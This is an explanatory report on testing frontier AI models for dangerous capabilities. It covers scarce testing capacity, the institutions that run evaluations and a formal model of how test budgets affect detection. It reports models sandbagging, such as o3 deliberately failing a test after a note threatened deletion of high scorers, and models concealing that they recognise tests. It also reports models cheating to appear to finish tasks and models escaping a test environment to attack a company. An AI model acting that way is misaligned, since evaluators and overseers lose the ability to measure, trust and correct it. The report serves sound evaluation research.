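# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities: how to divide scarce testing capacity, and which institutions should do it

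## What dangerous-capability tests are, and what is scarce

A dangerous-capability test, or evaluation, is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI model to find out whether it can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The tests usually cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to work for long periods without supervision, including on AI research. Testers concentrate on frontier models, which are at or near the highest current level of general capability, because nobody yet knows what those models can do. AI companies test their own models. Government institutes and a few independent organisations also test them, usually in the weeks or days before release.

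Companies have tied release decisions to test results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that names capabilities the company would consider intolerable without safeguards. A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or government has committed to act. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a typical threshold: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company can release a model that tests below the threshold. If a model tests above it, the company may train the model to refuse certain requests from the general public, limit who can use it, or delay its release while changing and retesting it.

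### One danger, tested several ways

To test whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, for example, a developer can start cheaply by running the new model on standard sets of biology questions and comparing its scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop. If it scores higher, testers look for a bottleneck, a step that specialists believe keeps amateurs from succeeding, such as working out why an experiment has gone wrong. They give the model troubleshooting problems and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. The most expensive option is a simulation, in which researchers recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, assign everyone a harmless task that resembles the dangerous work, and count how many in each group succeed.

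These methods can give conflicting results. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the model group.) It also cites a trial in which 153 people did the work in a laboratory, where access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed the sequence of steps. A developer would have reason to restrict the model after seeing only the first result, but might release it after seeing only the second.

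The answer also depends on who is using the model and what resources they have, so a test result is meaningful only when both are stated. In 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and recovered 16 that worked. As CSIS points out, this took expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so the method offers little to a novice but possibly a good deal to a well-equipped laboratory with bad intentions.

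### Why a failed task proves little

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failure is much less conclusive because the test may miss a capability the model has. Such a miss is called a false negative, and it can happen in several ordinary ways.

A small sample alone can cause a study to miss a real effect. If a model doubled the success rate from 5 percent to 10 percent, an experiment with 153 people split evenly into two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. This example is an illustration, not an interpretation of the actual trial, but it shows why the Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results from even the most realistic studies.

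A more common cause is weak elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A model trained for safety may refuse a question it could answer, and its score then looks much like that of a model that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore keep versions with fewer restrictions for testing, sometimes with extra training in the skill that worries them. How hard testers should try to elicit an ability depends on what a real attacker could do, and the attacker has more time. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so an ability that testers could not elicit may appear months later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for this, or treating results as valid only for a limited period.

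The model may also change between the test and the release. Testers who want to finish before launch often have to begin on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Later training can add abilities that the checkpoint lacked. Some developers are trying to test an early checkpoint and then use automated measures to confirm that the final model has stayed close to it, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

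A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, or deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers in its reasoning and then submitted a failing score. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, though the note gave it a motive to fail. The experimenters caught the behaviour because they could read the model's reasoning.

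That second condition may be weakening. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, against 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Testers who rely on what a model writes would miss most of this. Recognising a test does not necessarily mean failing it on purpose, though. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve any goal that outlasts the task. They do cheat to finish the task, or to look as if they had, as METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found repeatedly in its *Progress Report* (2026). Such cheating raises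 scores, so testers have to check surprising successes as well as failures.

### Who does the testing

Developers have by far the most resources for testing a model, but they also want to sell it. They hold the model itself, the versions with fewer restrictions, the training records and the computers, and their testers can directly ask the people who built it.

The second group is government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test some models before release by agreement with the companies. Third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither the model's developer nor its customer, also run tests. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously and SecureBio on biology. Others include Apollo Research and Irregular, both named in the survey of the field in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,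 2026). Academics test models too, mostly with the same access as any paying user.

The independent sector is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI companies, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, had around 35 employees at the time of a press report cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Thirty organisations of that size would employ about a thousand people, but most are probably smaller, so the total is more likely in the hundreds. This is only a rough inference from two numbers.

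Funding has grown faster than staff. METR received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That October, a philanthropic collaboration raised about $38 million for a joint testing project of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In 2026, METR secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024, but donors may pay out a commitment over several years, so it is not comparable with one year's contributions.

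### What is in short supply

Even before the latest commitments considerably eased METR's funding constraint, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was finding people. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to hire enough researchers. The work requires people who understand how frontier models behave and can design a sound experiment, often with expertise in a field such as virology, and AI companies want the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and academics as part-time auditors, which would widen the pool, but not quickly.

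Time before release is scarcer still. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. Nobody can recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and run a controlled trial in so little time, so the studies that come closest to measuring real danger mostly happen outside the release schedule, on models already in use. Starting earlier would help, but evaluators would then be testing a checkpoint further from the finished product.

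Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the lowest level, they can only send in questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access lets them examine its internal parameters. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the start of 2026 had only black-box access, and even that was unreliable because companies changed models in the middle of a test or substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded.

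An evaluator can have generous access to a model without knowing how its developer trained it or uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. One exception is a report on risk in early 2026, for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them. METR says this access let it state conclusions without the caveats of its earlier work.

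Long autonomous tasks need a lot of computing, and outside evaluators can spend only a fraction of what developers can. But a larger budget doesn't help once testers reach a cap on their use of a model. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers describe sharing a single connection to a model with other testers and soon hitting such a cap.

Testers also need a safe place to run tests. A cyber evaluation has to be realistic enough to show what a model can do and closed enough to keep the model from attacking anyone outside. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. Few small nonprofits could build secure cyber ranges (closed networks for practice attacks) or controlled biological facilities, and CSIS wants Congress to fund both.

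The last shortage is of tests that are hard enough. Once every leading model scores near the top of a test, the scores no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, as much as a quarter of METR's spending in 2024, and each would stop being useful for testing once it became public.

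Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes much of this scarcity to the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he regards short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests as consequences. That seems right for time and access, because no donor can buy another week before a launch or a look at internal records if the developer does not offer it. It explains the price of unpublished software flaws less well, because a legal right to test would not make them cheaper. Donors and governments can help ease the shortages of tests, computing and secure facilities now, and of staff over some years.

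### Five questions

With so little to go round, any arrangement for testing settles five questions, whether or not its designers thought about them.

Testers have to choose which models to examine and which dangers to test for. They might examine only the most capable models, or every major release, or include open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot then recall. The choice of dangers is limited by expertise and time, since a virologist cannot fill in for a specialist in cyberattacks, and a week spent testing for one danger is not available for another.

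Dangerous-capability tests usually take place just before a model's public release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues in remarks quoted by Axios that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or in the company's own tests. On that view, testing should begin during training.

Testing requires deciding who runs the tests and who bears the expense. A developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a clean result, while an outside evaluator is more independent but usually has less information. The expense includes evaluators' salaries and computing, as well as the cost of delay if a company holds back a finished model for another three weeks of testing.

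## A formal model of dividing tests between present and future dangers

A tester with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on dangers that today's AI systems may already pose and how much on worse ones that later systems may bring. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, Teesside University, England, 2024) presents a small mathematical model of that choice. It examines how the placing of tests affects how far they understate a system's danger and how late they show that the system has crossed a danger threshold. The numbers are made up for illustration, so the useful results are the direction of the effects and the reasons for them.

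### What the model assumes

In the model, danger is measured on a single scale, y, from 0 to some maximum. An AI system that can explain how viruses replicate might sit near the bottom, and one that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would sit much higher. Each test is designed to detect danger at a particular level, so testers can order their tests by severity. The most capable system at time t has a true danger level, yₜ, which rises as AI improves and which nobody can observe directly.

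A system always fails tests for dangers above its true level, so the tests produce no false alarms. It should pass tests at or below that level, but any test may miss the capability, for instance because testers chose poor prompts. Testers estimate the system's level as the highest at which any test succeeds, so their estimate can be too low but never too high.

How often the tests succeed depends on their sensitivity, r(y), which can vary with the level of danger. Sensitivity is a rate per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1. Tests covering one unit of the scale have an 86 percent chance of detecting a capability that the system has if their sensitivity is 2, and a 39 percent chance if it is 0.5. Testers can raise sensitivity at a given level by building more or better tests for it, or by working harder on elicitation.

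The derivation needs one more assumption, stated in an appendix, that failures on different tests are independent. If a system fails all the more severe tests, its chance of passing the next one down is unchanged.

### From sensitivity to an estimate

Let F(y) be the chance that the estimate comes out at y or lower. For the estimate to land in a thin slice of the scale at y, the tests in that slice must detect the capability, and all the tests above it must miss. The first has a chance of r(y) times the width of the slice, and the second has a chance of F(y). The probability density of the estimate, f(y), is therefore

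f(y) = r(y) × F(y)

Since f is the slope of F, dividing both sides by F(y) gives

d ln F(y) / dy = r(y)

The estimate cannot exceed the true level, so F(yₜ) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Integrating both sides from y up to yₜ then gives

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The chance that the tests place a system's danger at or below a given level, when the true level is higher, falls exponentially with the total sensitivity between the two levels. If sensitivity is 2 everywhere and a system's true level is 5, the estimate will be 4 or lower about 14 percent of the time, and 3 or lower less than 2 percent of the time. Statisticians call r the reversed hazard rate, a term from survival analysis, which they normally use to study how long machines or patients last.

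Bova and colleagues judge a set of tests by three measures. One is the underestimate, the average gap between the true level and the estimate. With a constant sensitivity k, this gap soon settles at 1/k, so tests with a sensitivity of 2 understate danger by half a unit on average and tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 by two units. They define bias as the average estimate minus the true level and call it positive, but their formula gives a negative number because the estimate never exceeds the true level. They evidently mean the size of the gap, which is also what they plot, so the slip does not affect their results.

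The chance of missing a threshold altogether is exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of testing between the threshold and the top of the scale. Tests below the threshold do not affect this chance, because a system that passes them might still be below the threshold.

The detection lag is the average delay between a system crossing the threshold and the tests detecting it, counting only the cases in which the tests eventually detect the crossing. Bad tests can therefore have a short lag if they rarely detect anything but detect it quickly when they do. The authors assume that test results persist as AI improves. A test that missed a capability in one system goes on missing it in the next, and only the tests that the latest advance has brought within reach add new information.

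### A worked example

The scale ends at 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by 1 in each time step. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The stronger set detects the threshold crossing after half a step on average and almost never misses it. The weaker set takes about one and a half steps and misses the crossing just over 8 percent of the time. Bova and colleagues consider this a good result for such insensitive tests and attribute it to consistency, because the weaker set covers the whole scale and so has many chances to detect the crossing.

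They then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. Between the threshold and the top of the scale, the stronger set now has one unit at sensitivity 2 and four units at 0.1, for a total of 2.4, so its chance of a miss is exp(−2.4), or about 0.09. The weaker set's total is 0.9, so its chance of a miss is exp(−0.9), or about 0.41. The weaker set's average lag falls slightly, from about 1.5 steps to 1.27, because most of its late detections have become misses, which the average excludes.

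The underestimate also grows quickly above level 6. When the true level reaches 10, the formulas give an average estimate of about 6.4 for the stronger set and 5.4 for the weaker one. To officials who watched only the estimates, progress in dangerous capabilities would appear to level off because the tests could not measure higher levels well.

Something like this has happened to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The longest available tasks take a human about 30 hours, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes extending the range as difficult. There would be few tasks suitable for measuring a model that could do a month's work.

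The tests fail differently when the two sensitivities are reversed, so that the tests are weak up to level 6 and strong above it. Even the stronger set then finds almost nothing before the threshold, and a system with a true level of 5 gets an average estimate of about 1. The lag rises from half a step to about 1.4 steps. As the true level goes from 6 to 7, the average estimate jumps from 1.5 to 6, so the tests detect the crossing too late for anyone to prepare for it.

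When the tests leave a gap in the middle, the estimate tracks the true level accurately at first and then falls behind. If testers cover everything below 4 and above 6 at a sensitivity of 2 and nothing in between, the estimate stays at about 3.5 while the true level climbs from 4 to 6. The threshold lies inside the gap, so the tests cannot show that a system has crossed it until at least one step later. The lag is about 1.5 steps, the same as for the weaker set in the first example, although the tests on either side of the gap are four times as sensitive as that set.

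In the last variation, a government moves the threshold to 8, where sensitivity is only 0.1. The chance of a miss is then about 82 percent for both sets. The stronger set's better tests are all below level 6, so they make no difference. The average lag is only about one step despite the high chance of a miss, so lag alone is a poor guide.

### Setting the alarm early

With a lower threshold, tests have more chance to detect a crossing before danger rises much further. Developers' practical version of this is a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that because a company cannot test constantly, it picks a test result that should mean the model is still some distance short of the real threshold. The company measures this distance in months or in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training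 methods.

Suppose such a buffer puts the alarm at level 3 and the real threshold at level 5, and the tests' sensitivity is constant. In the detection model, the stronger set of tests will have raised the alarm by the time a system reaches level 5 in 98 percent of cases, and the weaker set in 63 percent. The same buffer therefore gives less protection with weaker tests, so a developer needs to know something about how sensitive its tests are before choosing the buffer's size. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework mentions a safety buffer without describing what it is or how it determines the frequency of testing.

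In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt the idea of a buffer. They point out that it works only if milder capabilities appear first and testers notice them in time. The gap between the warning and the danger could be smaller than expected, so that a model reaches both between one test and the next. Both could also appear together, for example because a new way of eliciting capabilities improves them at the same time. In the detection model, danger rises smoothly along one scale and always passes through the milder levels first, so the model can represent testers missing a warning but not a danger that arrives without one.

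### Splitting the budget

Bova and colleagues simulated how a set of tests grows over time. They found that testers who concentrate on dangers close to the current frontier underestimate the danger by more and more, because they decide where to build new tests from their last estimate, which was already too low. If the true level is 4.5, the estimate is 3, and everyone expects danger to rise by 1, the testers build new tests around level 4. The next system reaches 5.5, but the highest result those tests can give is 4, and the testers plan the next round from that low estimate. The simulations also showed that a sudden acceleration in danger makes the underestimate worse, because testers who extrapolate from their past estimates will expect the acceleration too late.

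The August 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the same habit among companies, which raise the difficulty gradually as new models pass the old tests. As a result, AI could match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. The essay calls for building much harder tests early.

The other finding is that testers who go to the opposite extreme, and look only for the crossing of one threshold, can't see the trend that leads up to it. A government needs time to prepare research and policy for the crossing, and if it sees no sign of danger approaching, it may cut the testing budget or encourage faster development. It may also have set the threshold too high, in which case harm below it would go unnoticed, especially if several moderate capabilities are more dangerous together than any is alone.

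The paper therefore advises splitting a fixed budget between severe tests and tests near the estimated frontier. It doesn't specify the proportion, but its formulas can be used to compare different splits. The table below does this with invented numbers. Testers have ten units of sensitivity to divide, and each unit uses the same amount of the budget at any level of danger. The threshold is again at 5.

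| Where the budget goes | Underestimate when danger reaches 5 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Lag, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below the threshold (2 from level 0 to 5) | 0.5 | 100% | none detected |
| All just above it (5 from level 5 to 7) | 5.0 | under 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Evenly over the scale (1 from level 0 to 10) | 1.0 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Half below, half just above (1 from level 0 to 5, 2.5 from 5 to 7) | 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.4 |

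The half-and-half split tracks danger as well as the even one does and detects the crossing in less than half the time. Its drawback is that it has no tests above level 7, so testers would soon have to build more. The comparison also assumes that severe tests cost the same as other tests per unit of sensitivity. If they cost twice as much, the same half of the budget buys a sensitivity of only 1.25 above the threshold, and the chance of a miss rises from under 1 percent to about 8 percent. Some severe tests are expensive, as the market price of unpublished software flaws indicates.

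The paper also advises starting early. Testers who start late have to spend more in less time to reach the same sensitivity. With fewer past measurements, they also know less about how fast danger is rising and are more likely to build their tests at the wrong level. Money can make up for some of the lost time, but it cannot buy measurements that testers failed to take last year, and because the field is short of trained staff, it may not buy extra tests quickly either.

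### How competition could starve testing

Bova and colleagues also simulate a testing budget that starts high and then falls. Developers' early investment produces a stock of good tests somewhat ahead of the frontier, and the underestimate shrinks. Investment then drops as AI systems become more capable and more profitable. The systems advance past the tests that the early money paid for, sensitivity near the frontier collapses, and a large underestimate appears just beyond the threshold. The chance of ever detecting the crossing becomes very small. The early success makes this worse, because by then society may believe that it understands the dangers well.

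The fall in investment is an input to the simulation, so the simulation is no evidence that it will happen. The idea comes from earlier models of technology races, in which developers cut spending on safety because the first to release a product gains a large advantage. Having many users helps an AI product attract more, which raises the value of being first. A company that can guess when its rival will release has a deadline for finishing its own tests.

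After a system is released, testing no longer has a deadline and many more people can do it, but the authors doubt that this makes up for the loss. Competition leaves evaluators little time to build tests for the next system. Companies may also compete to look safe, which favours tests of risks that tend to fall as systems improve. If developers release a few large improvements instead of many small ones, testers get fewer measurements to estimate how danger grows with capability.

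There is some evidence of this pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, and that people involved described less thorough work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This reply is partly fair, because the detection model depends on a test's sensitivity, and a faster test need not be less sensitive. But the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve further training of the model and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. If so, the company was losing sensitivity where the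 danger was greatest, and faster automated tests would not replace the demanding ones it had left out.

The commercial race has become more intense since then. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI and Anthropic both heading for stock-market listings in September 2026, in competition with each other and with China. Yet spending on tests does not seem to have followed the simulated path. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies investing in tests they can use throughout a model's development. NPR reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Donors have greatly increased METR's funding.

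Bova and colleagues allowed for such a reversal. They expected testing after release to change people's estimates of danger only slowly until a new system caused a surprising and concrete hazard. The events of 2026 fit that exception. Competition has plausibly shortened the time for testing each model, but total investment in testing has probably risen. Whether sensitivity near the frontier has gone up or down depends on how fast the frontier has moved, which nobody has measured.

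### Other reasons why severe dangers are harder to detect

Bova and colleagues list other barriers besides money. A test measures a proxy for a dangerous capability, and the proxy may be poor. Developers who train visible dangerous behaviour out of a system may leave it equally dangerous and harder to detect. Sandbagging also makes tests less sensitive. These problems can make tests that once worked less effective, so evaluators have to keep repairing tests for the lower end of the scale while they build tests for the upper end.

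Sensitivity does not necessarily fall steadily as danger rises. The paper's example is deception. A system with a little skill at deception may deceive only in circumstances that suit it, so testers need to try a wide range of situations to detect the skill. As the system becomes able to deceive in more settings, the skill becomes easier to detect. A system that is very good at deception may then deceive the evaluators, and sensitivity falls again.

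Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on evaluation, told NPR that test results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some failures of AI agents may appear only in real use, so testing before release is inadequate for them. In the detection model, sensitivity before release may be close to zero at those points on the scale, however much anyone spends.

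Two of the barriers on the list are failures to act on good tests. A company with a deadline may dismiss a warning as a false alarm and put its effort into justifying the dismissal. Or it may publish only the risk that remains after it adds safeguards, even when these are new and unproven, and keep training the system regardless of what the system could do without them. In both cases the tests have already detected the danger, so the detection lag is nominally short and more sensitive tests would not help.

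### What a government might do

Bova and colleagues sketch six situations for a government that wants to avoid even a moderate risk of catastrophe.

| What officials see | What may explain it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities look safe, but testing was limited and minor concerns are appearing | Tests understate the risk, perhaps badly | Invest in old and new kinds of tests, aim beyond the reported problems, and mandate current best practice |
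| Danger rises slowly and steadily, far from any threshold, without incidents | The estimates may be good | Build new tests near the threshold and write down beforehand what results would show that the estimates are wrong |
| The same steady rise, but new tests show much faster growth in several dangers | Danger has accelerated, or the old tests missed it | Require more extensive testing and follow-up tests |
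| Past systems proved more dangerous than they seemed at release, and much stronger ones are due soon | The new systems may cross the threshold undetected | Require developers to scale up in small steps, and consider a coordinated pause |
| Funding for new tests has fallen and measured danger is growing more slowly, while companies plan far larger training runs | Danger may really be slowing, or the tests may be too weak to tell | Give priority to testing current and new systems, and keep a strong testing field ready for sudden advances |
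| AI is transforming the economy with little visible harm, but testing has deteriorated | Systems may already have crossed thresholds | Test for the most severe dangers, keep AI out of critical systems without strong evidence of safety, and seek international limits |

Several rows involve the same difficulty: a low estimate can come from a safe system or from weak tests, and officials have to know which before they can relax. The true level is more than one unit above the estimate about 14 percent of the time at a sensitivity of 2, and about 90 percent of the time at 0.1. The most practical of the responses is to record predictions before running new tests near the threshold, since this lets officials find out that their estimates are wrong before the threshold is reached.

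The responses in the last three rows depend on more than the formulas. Whether to slow AI development depends on how much harm a dangerous system would do and how much harm a delay would do, and the detection model includes neither. A government willing to take more risk could accept the same estimates and do less.

### Can anyone measure sensitivity?

Bova and colleagues tried to connect their model to real tests but could not. They looked at Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which an AI system deceives people in pursuit of a goal they did not intend, and at METR's tests of an OpenAI model on software and machine-learning research. Apollo reports the share of responses in which a system schemed. METR reports the share of tasks a system completed, with credit for intermediate steps on very difficult tasks. Neither figure is a sensitivity, because measuring sensitivity would require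 running the tests on systems whose true level of danger was already known and counting how often the tests detected it. Bova and colleagues call for such experiments to calibrate the estimates.

Much depends on whether such experiments can work. If testers knew that their sensitivity was 0.5 at every level, they could estimate the true level fairly well by adding two units to their average estimate. Without that knowledge, they have only a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers will have only a lower bound as long as they judge capabilities by observed behaviour, because they have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a system can do. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one common kind. When another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent of them at the first attempt,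 and all of them when it was allowed several attempts.

That example also counts against the assumption that test results persist. In the detection model, a test that has missed a capability will keep missing it, so testers gain nothing by repeating it. In reality, they can gain a great deal by repeating an old test with better tools. Some of the budget should probably pay for this retesting, which is left out when the budget is divided only between present and future dangers.

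Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about systems that act on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find. Evaluators with access to less restricted versions of a model could plausibly outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a hostile government. An autonomous system might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. The sensitivity testers need therefore depends on whether they are worried about amateurs, hostile governments or autonomous systems, but the detection model gives each level of danger a single figure.

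The results look good mainly because the model assumes that misses are independent. In practice, one cause can spoil all the tests. Suppose that in one case out of ten a system recognises that people are testing it and underperforms throughout. The chance of missing a threshold is then at least 10 percent, however many tests there are, whereas the formula gives the stronger set in the worked example a chance of less than 0.01 percent. More tests at more levels protect against independent misses, but evaluators also need methods that fail in different ways, such as examining a system's internal workings as well as its answers, to protect against a shared cause.

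The paper also acknowledges that real tests produce false alarms. When the estimate is the highest level detected, a single false success above the system's true level makes it too high. With 50 tests above that level, each with a 2 percent chance of a false success, this will happen about 64 percent of the time. Checking surprising successes for cheating and other errors leaves less money for new tests.

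### One scale and one frontier

A single scale of danger is a large simplification, though a single scale of general ability has some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories it was 0.68, so a model that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common component in the scores and a second of borderline significance. The second component roughly distinguishes models that are good at acting on their own but weak at vision and mathematics.

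Danger differs from general ability, and a single ranking cannot show whether a system that can find software flaws is more or less dangerous than one that can help with a virus. Capabilities can also combine. CSIS describes the attack on Hugging Face as an early case in which strong capabilities and a loss of control multiplied each other's risk. Testing each separately might have shown two moderate dangers and missed the serious danger they posed together. Bova and colleagues list the relationships between several measures of danger among their open questions. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova 2025) presents a later model that adds costs and budgets, but it also leaves these relationships to future work. The advice to spread tests over near and distant dangers is probably sound within a single field such as cyberattacks, but it doesn't help in dividing money between fields.

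The detection model also tracks only the true capability level of the most capable system at a given time, whereas an evaluator also has to choose which models to test. Testers could promptly detect the first model to cross a threshold and still have no time left for a second company's model that crosses it three months later, or for an open-weight model. METR's record is an example of how one small organisation has chosen among models.

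## What happens when the budget cannot cover the hardest tests

The 2024 model includes a testing budget but not the cost of each test. In a short 2025 paper, Bova added these costs, using data from METR's time-horizon tests to estimate how the cost of running a task rises with its difficulty. He then simulated testers who skip the most expensive tasks because they cannot afford them. On a tight budget, testers who added up their results in a common way detected a dangerous capability late or never, while those who fitted a curve to the same results, as METR does, still detected it on time.

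### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps) attempts each task six times.

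Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. To describe the decline, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(x − h)))

Here p is the chance of success, and x is the base-2 logarithm of the human time in seconds, so x rises by 1 each time the human time doubles. The slope s sets how steeply p falls as x rises. At x = h the chance is one half, and the human time at that point is the model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.73 will complete a two-hour task about 32 percent of the time, a four-hour task 19 percent and an eight-hour task 10 percent.

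The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. A model succeeds about half the time on average near its horizon, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

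### The price of a full evaluation

Bova compared the cost of each model's attempts with the time the task takes a human, adjusting for failed attempts, which tend to be cheaper. Cost roughly doubled whenever human time doubled, so he set the cost of a task at difficulty x to 2ˣ units. He defined a full evaluation as one whose tasks cover the range over which the model's expected success rate falls from 90 to 10 percent. Tasks far outside that range would add little information, because testers could guess the results.

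His danger threshold is a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which he describes as roughly two weeks. That is about 291 hours, or 12 days around the clock. METR measures tasks by the working hours people need to complete them, so on its measure this is a task of more than seven full-time weeks.

Suppose that for a model exactly at this threshold, the full range runs from x = 17 to x = 23. The easiest task then takes a person 36 hours and the hardest about 2,330 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. With tasks spread evenly over the range, the total cost is proportional to 2²³ − 2¹⁷. If testers can pay only a fraction q of it and drop the hardest tasks first, the highest difficulty they can still afford, u, satisfies

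2ᵘ = 2¹⁷ + q(2²³ − 2¹⁷)

With half the budget, testers can still reach 22.0. They lose only the last of the range's six doublings of human time, because that doubling takes slightly more of the budget than the other five combined. With a tenth of the budget, they reach 19.9, just below the threshold.

### Two ways to read the same results

Evaluators usually report the percentage of tasks a model solves, and some define danger thresholds the same way. Bova argues that this relies on an unstated judgement about how severe the chosen tasks are. To make the judgement explicit, he multiplies the success rate at each difficulty level by the level and adds up the results. The alarm sounds when this weighted score reaches the value that a model at the danger threshold would get in a full evaluation, which is about 62.5 in his simulation and 57 in the example here.

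The table applies his formulas to the example and shows expected scores, without the random variation he simulated. The last column assumes the horizon doubles every seven months and the budget stays at the same share of the full cost.

| Budget | Hardest affordable task, in human hours | Success rate on it at the threshold | Weighted score at the threshold | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
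| Full | 2,330 | 10% | 57 | none |
| Half | 1,183 | 19% | 54 | 7 months |
| A quarter | 610 | 31% | 49 | 22 months |
| A tenth | 266 | 52% | 39 | 5 years |

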